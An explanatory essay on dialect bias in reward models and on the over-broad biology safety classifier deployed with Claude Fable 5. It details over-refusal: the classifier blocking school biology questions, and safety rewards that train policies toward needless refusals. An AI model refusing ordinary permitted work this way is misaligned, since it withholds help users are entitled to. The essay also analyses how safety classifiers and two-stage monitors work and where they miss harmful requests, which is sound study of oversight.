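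These findings don't contradict those of Mire and colleagues, because the two studies varied different things. The two sets of findings also have different consequences for training. If a reward model subtracts 0.43 points from every answer to an AAE prompt, the penalty cancels out in the ideal-policy formula, in GRPO and in best-of-n, because all three depend only on how answers to the same prompt compare. The policy therefore learns what it would have learned without the penalty. A penalty on responses written in AAE doesn't cancel out, because those responses are compared with standard ones for the same prompt.

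A constant penalty on AAE prompts would still do harm if developers compared scores across prompts. For example, a developer might fine-tune only on conversations that score above a fixed threshold. This would exclude conversations with AAE speakers more often, much as Welbl and colleagues' filtering of web pages removed AAE documents more often.

Elle also scored single tokens as answers to a request to name the greatest thing ever. Nine of the ten reward models gave higher average scores to tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", than to tokens found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The tenth showed almost no difference. This is evidence against a blanket penalty on AAE vocabulary, but the two sets of tokens differ in meaning and formality, and few of them make sense as answers.

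A better experiment would have AAE speakers answer the same prompts in both AAE and standard English. It would also include a standard English version with misspellings about as unusual as the AAE spellings, following Kim and colleagues' test with typos. If a reward model scored the AAE version lowest, the cause would be the dialect and not just odd spelling.

LLM judges that label preference pairs could also add bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models judging traits from tweets showed more bias against AAE when they compared tweets in the two dialects than when they rated each tweet separately. Naming the dialect increased the bias, whereas in Sap and colleagues' experiment it made human annotators less likely to call AAE tweets offensive. A remedy that reduces bias in human annotators may therefore increase it in LLM judges.

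### Other groups and their opinions

Testing other groups is harder when no matching texts exist. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to test reward models without such texts. They treated researchers in eight fields, including physics and economics, as social groups and collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each field. Eight reward models then scored each abstract as a response to a request to write one for that title. Every reward model's average scores differed significantly between fields, and Song and colleagues conclude that all eight models are unfair.

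That conclusion assumes that the abstracts in every field are equally good responses. Experts wrote them all, so they are competent, but abstracts in one field may be longer, clearer or easier to connect with their titles, and an accurate reward model could reasonably score them higher. Most of the reward models ranked the fields similarly, which could reflect a shared bias or real differences between the texts. The prompts also differ, and scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

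They also report that the best reward models are the fairest, but their measure can't support this. It divides the largest gap between two fields' average scores by the overall average score. If a reward model gives two fields averages of 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the overall average. Adding 10 to every score reduces this to 9% without changing how the model ranks responses. One reward model got −112%, presumably because its average score was negative. Nemotron, the top-ranked model on RewardBench, had the second-smallest gap by this measure but the second-largest differences between fields relative to the variation within them.

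*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) shows how much the choice of test sentences can affect measured differences between groups. The language model GLM, used as a hate speech classifier, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the comparison used the same sentences for every group, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false positives involved slurs that Black people have reclaimed, a category the test included only for some groups. But differences in how often classifiers missed hate speech mostly remained when the sentences were the same.

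Groups can also differ in what they want an answer to say. In an earlier study, Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked whose opinions reward models favor. Seven open reward models scored every possible answer to questions from US opinion surveys, and a formula turned the scores into probabilities. Elle then compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups:

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers / largest possible distance)

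For ordered answers, the distance is the amount of probability that has to move times the number of steps it moves. Suppose a reward model gives "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, while a group's answers split 20%, 30% and 50%. Matching them means moving 0.3 by two steps, a distance of 0.6. The largest possible distance is 2, so the alignment is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.70.

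Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups. On a second dataset, the reward models' alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was largely the same across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. On the US surveys, the models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. Adding a description of the user's group to the prompt had little effect and usually didn't improve alignment.

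The agreement between reward models may partly come from the method. If a reward model's scores barely differ, the formula gives every answer about the same probability, and the reward model will look closest to whichever groups are most evenly divided. Doubling its scores would change its measured alignment without changing how it ranks the answers. A simpler check would be to count how often a reward model's top answer is also the group's most common one.

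### Whether reward models pass the gap on

There is direct evidence that toxicity filters affect language models. Welbl and colleagues trained models with and without a filter, and Xu and colleagues compared a model before and after detoxification. Both studies used small models from before ChatGPT, so the size of the effect may differ today.

The evidence for reward models is much weaker, because Mire and colleagues, Song and colleagues and Elle all measured scores without training a policy. Elle found that eight finished language models, including GPT-5.5, were 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points less accurate when the reasoning problems were worded in AAE. But base models, which have had no training on rewards, already predicted the AAE versions less well, with an average loss about 0.56 higher. At least part of the gap therefore probably comes from earlier training.

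*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six language models all gave higher probability to continuations in standard English than to ones in AAE, even after a passage in AAE. Training on the reward models in *Rejected Dialects* might produce this preference, but it would also be expected from pretraining data with little AAE. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation 59.9% of the time after an AAE passage, while Gemma-3 chose the AAE one 63.4% of the time.

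Research by Hofmann and colleagues, summarized in *Dialect vs Demographics*, addresses the effect of human feedback more directly. Language models described African Americans more positively when a prompt mentioned race, but still made negative judgments about people who wrote in AAE. The contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Feedback may have taught these models to avoid open prejudice without changing how they respond to dialect. If so, it failed to remove an existing bias, which is different from a reward model creating one. The newer models also differed from the older ones in many other ways, so feedback may not explain the contrast.

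A direct test would be to train two policies from the same starting model, one with an ordinary reward model and the other with a reward model trained on additional comparisons written and labeled by speakers of African American English (AAE). AAE speakers would then judge both policies' answers. They would rate correctness and helpfulness separately from dialect, since some of them may prefer replies in standard English, while correct and helpful answers are better for all of them.

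## The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5

A safety classifier can flag some subjects more than others, just as it can with dialects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it included a classifier that flagged almost every question about biology, even those from high-school coursework. Anthropic had made the classifier this broad on purpose, and in August it retrained the classifier to let most everyday biology questions through.

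### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Fable 5 is open to everyone. It shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed and which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, separate AI systems called classifiers screen Fable 5's traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a rival model. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), which Anthropic calls a fallback. Developers using the API get a refusal unless they set up a fallback themselves.

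Anthropic already ran narrower classifiers for chemical and biological weapons on all its recent frontier models. The new classifier covered most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it expanded coverage because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for the task. The same skill could help someone design a gene therapy or a dangerous virus.

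Anthropic's most serious category of biological risk is a model that can stand in for the few experts able to develop a new kind of weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of this, but less clearly than earlier models had. The company also acknowledged that it had prioritized its classifiers' coverage over their precision to launch sooner.

A precise biology classifier is hard to build because the same knowledge often has good and bad uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of making a live vaccine, which requires growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Someone with bad intentions can also describe a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic expected a broad classifier to frustrate many legitimate users, but estimated that waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by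 weeks or months for everyone.

### Choosing a threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Blocking it makes sense if the expected cost of answering is greater than the expected cost of turning away a harmless user:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

This is the same as blocking whenever

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The developer should then block a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless, because its 0.1% chance of being harmful is well above the threshold. Anthropic hasn't published its threshold or any figures for how bad each error is, but it makes the same kind of argument, that a false alarm annoys someone while a miss could contribute to a catastrophe.

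When the classifier blocks a request, the request falls back to Opus. A harmless user still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the request were refused, which justifies a lower threshold. But a malicious user may get an answer too, if Opus's own safeguards allow it. The block then prevents only the extra harm that Fable could have enabled, which depends on how much more capable Fable is than Opus.

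A newer pair of models provides some evidence on the size of that gap. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise in which teams worked on difficult scientific problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If these estimates are roughly right, the weaker model already provides a good part of the help to both honest and dishonest users.

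Under this formula, the right decision also depends on who is asking. A virology question might have a 0.1% chance of being harmful when it comes from an anonymous account and a 0.001% chance when it comes from a researcher whose employer Anthropic has checked. With a threshold of 0.01%, the right decision is to block the anonymous account's question and answer the researcher's, but a classifier that reads only the text can't do this because the words are identical.

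### A low average and a blocked subject

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That sounds mild, but the figure covers all subjects together, and most people don't ask about biology. Suppose 2% of requests concern biology, and the classifiers flag 90% of these and 0.1% of everything else. The overall rate is

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 1.9%

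A programmer would hardly notice the safeguards, while a biology student would lose access to Fable for nine questions out of ten.

The average also changes with the mix of questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test from June 2026, reports results by subject. Fable 5 was asked the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and told to reply with only the letter of the answer.

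| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how many phases can be in equilibrium in a three-component mixture. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so the prompt format did not cause the blocking.

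This evidence is thin because its source is anonymous, the questions were not a random sample, and the test used one coding client at one point in time. Still, if the true block rate for such questions were below 82%, 15 blocks out of 15 would happen less than 5% of the time. The more striking claim, that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, is much weaker. If the true rates were equal, a gap as large as 15 to 11 would appear about 10% of the time.

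The test counts all the blocked questions as false positives, but it is debatable whether they were classifier errors. Anthropic had decided to send most biology requests to Opus, so blocking questions about giraffes was correct under its rules, and the four virology questions that got through were the mistakes. The rules covered far more than the danger that motivated them. In the training data, this has the same effect as a systematic labeling error, except that Anthropic chose it knowingly. More training on the same labels would have made the classifier block harmless questions, such as those about giraffes, more reliably.

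Users experienced the blocks as errors. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

One flag can also affect later answers. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation after a fallback. A user can switch back, but the flagged request is still in the conversation and may set off the classifier again. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a paragraph in an attached document can trigger a fallback even if the user's question is unrelated to biology.

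### The August update

Anthropic updated the classifier on August 6 and announced the change the next day. The classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block and allow. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe in detail which harmless uses to allow, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

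People with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or how a cell works, benefit most, along with doctors and nurses who want help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% drop in biology fallbacks gives a rough idea of how imprecise the first classifier was. For every 1,000 fallbacks before the update, there are now about 150. If the new classifier still catches every dangerous or dual-use request that the old one caught, at most 150 of the original 1,000 were requests that Anthropic still wants to block, so at least 85% of the old flags were false positives by the new rules.

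Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 85% differently, as the reduction in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If such requests caused 60% of the original fallbacks and nothing else changed, cutting those fallbacks by 85% would reduce the total by only 51%. Both descriptions can be right if such requests caused nearly all the original fallbacks, or if the other fallbacks fell by about as much.

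The more important gap in the evidence is that Anthropic's announcement gives no false negative rate for either version of the classifier, though Anthropic says it checked that the new one would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The company's August Risk Report covers its models only up to July 15, before the update.

A cut in false positives can come from a better classifier or a more permissive one, and readers can't tell which without the false negative rate. Suppose that the scores of harmless biology requests follow a bell curve centered on 0, and those of dangerous requests a bell curve centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier flags every score above 0, it flags 50% of harmless requests and catches 97.7% of dangerous ones. Raising the threshold to 1.44 cuts false positives by 85%, to 7.5%, but the classifier then catches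 only 71% of dangerous requests. If retraining also raises the average score of dangerous requests to 3.44, the same threshold gives the same 85% cut, and the classifier still catches 97.7% of dangerous requests.

Anthropic's account is closer to the second case, since it says the classifier has become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. More detailed rules and new training data make this plausible. However, Anthropic also says it moved the boundary into what it calls the safety margin, a band of very likely benign requests that it had been blocking out of caution. Some loss of coverage would be acceptable in exchange for so many fewer false alarms, but outsiders can't tell whether there was any. Anthropic may have reasons to keep the miss rate private, since detailed figures could show attackers where to look.

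A classifier also misses every harmful request that never passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month lapse of this kind. A false negative rate measured on screened traffic would not include these misses. For example, a classifier that screens 90% of harmful requests and catches 95% of those catches 85.5% overall.

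### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Its *System Card* (2026) reports modest gains in biological ability over Mythos 5. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards but changed the cybersecurity ones. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them, and Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of that reduction comes from allowing a previously forbidden task, so it doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

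Anthropic chose to vet professional biologists rather than narrow the classifier further for them. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research. The first participants were all in the United States. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 9, 2026) describes the program as recently expanded. Fable 5.2 keeps strong biology safeguards, and the help page still advises against using any Fable model for professional biology research or drug development.

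According to the help page, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything, but not for requests that some of its other classifiers block at that stage. Anthropic explains that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, as of September 2026. It gives no rates, and it compares biology only with its own other classifiers. When the biology classifier blocks a harmless request, the user can now be charged and still not get a good answer.

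### Rare harm and false alarms

Anthropic has published false positive figures for two earlier systems, which guarded against a narrower range of dangerous requests. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first system raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%, and that its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop, although the first figure is an increase in the refusal rate and the second is the rate itself.

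Even a false positive rate of 0.05% produces many false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful and the classifier catches 95 of them. The table shows the results for the two published figures, both treated as false positive rates. The last row shows the false positive rate at which half of all flags would be correct.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Harmful exchanges caught | Share of flags that are correct |
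|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 95 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.00095% | 95 | 95 | 50% |

The last column is called precision. The figure of 100 harmful exchanges is made up, since nobody outside the company knows the real number, but precision stays low for any plausible guess. With 1,000 harmful exchanges, it would be only 16% at the lower published rate.

Whether 1.9% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged exchange. It is tolerable if the user gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, but far too low for closing accounts automatically. If people review each flag and spend two minutes on it, the reduction in false alarms cuts the work from about 1,270 hours for 38,095 flags to about 170 hours for 5,095.

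These figures can't be carried over to Fable 5. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of the earlier work with wider coverage, and the launch figure counts sessions, while the earlier ones count queries. If a session has 20 requests and a classifier flags each one independently with a probability of 0.25%, then 4.9% of sessions contain at least one flag. A rate just under 5% per session could therefore correspond to about 0.25% per request. That is five times the earlier system's 0.05%, but it includes correct flags and flags on all the other subjects the safeguards cover.

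### Screening in two stages

The newer of the two earlier systems has a low rate because of its two-stage design. The first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers from inside the language model, much as the final layer of a reward model does. The model already computes those numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation and can check every exchange. The probe doesn't block exchanges itself but passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe with a larger classifier that reads the user's request and the model's answer together.

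A false positive from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the probe can be set to flag too many exchanges rather than too few. Suppose it flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly confirms 1% of those. The overall false positive rate is then 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. Out of 10 million harmless exchanges, about 500,000 would get a second check and 5,000 would be refused.

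Using the larger classifier only for a second look also saves computing power. If it uses 15% as much computation as the language model, running it on every exchange increases computation by 15%, while running it on 5% of exchanges adds only 0.75%. Anthropic reports that the complete two-stage system adds roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for its first system.

A harmful exchange escapes detection if either stage misses it. If the probe catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage confirms 97% of those, the system catches 95%. The second stage can't recover anything the probe missed, so the probe needs a low threshold.

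The design works best when the stages make different mistakes. In the example, the second stage wrongly confirms only 1% of the harmless exchanges that reach it. If it tended to make the same mistakes as the probe, it might confirm 20%, and the overall false positive rate would be 1%. Panels of LLM judges lose much of their value when the judges make the same mistakes. Anthropic found that its probe and its larger classifier each detect things that the other misses.

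However, using two stages would not have stopped the giraffe question from being flagged. If both stages learn from rules under which nearly all biology is off limits, both will flag it. Extra stages reduce accidental errors, but they don't correct errors in the rules.

### Calibration and language

A threshold such as 0.01% is useful only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate near zero, and expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, hardly tests this. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.01% to a large group of requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. It underestimates the risk by a factor of ten, yet this adds at most 0.0009 to its expected calibration error.

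Early open safety classifiers, often called guard models, were miscalibrated even by the ordinary measure. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets and found they tended to be overconfident. Their reliability also varied with which language model wrote the responses. Temperature scaling helped, as it does for image classifiers.

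A developer can avoid some of this trouble by ignoring the probabilities and choosing the threshold by trial. The developer collects a large sample of harmless traffic, finds the score that only 0.05% of it exceeds, and blocks everything above that score. This works even if the scores aren't calibrated. But it sets only the average false positive rate across that sample, so the rate can be far higher for one subject or language than for another. It also doesn't measure how often the classifier misses harmful requests, which requires a sample of them.

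Such gaps are likely in languages other than English because guard models are usually trained on much more English than any other language. In *RabakBench* (2025), Chua, Tan and colleagues tested 11 safety classifiers on Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil text written to reflect how people in Singapore use these languages, and found that performance dropped significantly. This resembles the dialect gaps in toxicity filters.

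The earlier bell curves show how a shared threshold creates this kind of gap. With the retrained classifier, dangerous requests in English score 3.44 on average, and a threshold of 1.44 catches 97.7% of them. If the classifier works less well in another language and dangerous requests in that language average 2.44, the same threshold catches only 84%. Lowering the threshold for that language would restore the catch rate but produce more false positives for the people who speak it. Avoiding that trade-off requires better training data in the language.

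### When the classifier becomes a reward

Fable 5's weights stayed the same throughout. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, can do the biology tasks that Fable 5 passes to Opus. In Anthropic's tests, both models rarely refused sensitive but harmless requests in other areas. Anthropic corrected the biology classifier in August, and the improvement reached users without any retraining of Fable 5.

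A developer can also use a safety classifier as a reward during training, in which case its mistakes do affect the model's weights. The main danger is that a classifier that checks only for harm gives every refusal the highest score, even when the question was reasonable, because a refusal contains nothing harmful.

Suppose a response gets a reward of 1 if the classifier allows it and 0 if the classifier flags it, and the starting model refuses 1% of school biology questions. If the classifier flags every real answer to these questions, refusals score one point higher than answers. Under the ideal-policy formula with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises the share of refusals from 1% to 99.6%.

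If the classifier instead flags a fifth of the answers based on their wording, training shifts the policy toward the other four fifths, and the share of refusals rises only from 1% to about 1.2%. This fits the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which policies learned to avoid whatever a verifier wrongly rejected and otherwise did fine. An error that covers a whole subject is much worse, because it leaves refusing as the only way to earn the reward. The broad rules Anthropic used at launch would have been far more damaging as a reward than they were as a filter.

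GRPO has the same weakness, since a lone refusal among seven flagged answers gets the strongest push that a group of eight can give.

Developers normally add a reward for helpfulness, which discourages refusals. If it favors a real answer by 0.8 points, the net advantage of refusing shrinks to 0.2, and the share of refusals rises to only 7%. If it favors a real answer by more than 1 point, refusals become rarer than they were at the start. But the same weight applies to requests that really are dangerous. If a full answer to one of those also earns more than 1 point for helpfulness, the policy learns to give it despite the penalty. Adjusting the weights can't fix this, because the safety reward penalizes answers to the school question and the dangerous one equally.

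In an OpenAI experiment reported in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues trained one policy with a reward based on human safety judgments. It was much safer than a policy trained only to be helpful, but its rate of needless refusals was almost 14 percentage points higher in a human evaluation.

A second policy learned from a reward based on explicit rules. A language model checked each response against short statements, such as whether it contained an apology or judged the user. The rules specified which of these were desirable for each kind of request, so refusing a harmless question lost points. This policy also became safer, with little increase in needless refusals. It scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for the policy trained on human judgments. As with Anthropic's revised constitution,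 much of the improvement came from stating explicitly what the model should allow.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, went further in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, with a method used for GPT-5. They grade the safety of the answer instead of whether the model should have refused the question, and multiply this by a grade for helpfulness. Suppose both grades run from 0 to 1. A detailed, dangerous answer gets 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might get 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might get 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favors the third kind of response. The researchers found that the method made models safer and more helpful than training them to refuse, with the clearest safety gains on dual-use questions.

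The product still depends on the grader. If the grader wrongly gives every detailed answer about cell biology a 0 for safety, the policy can do no better than to be vague, and students get a general explanation when they needed a specific one. This failure is milder than a refusal but harder to notice. Users are told when a fallback happens and can complain about it, as Fable 5's users did, but nothing tells them when a model has learned to leave things out. Correcting that also requires retraining the model.
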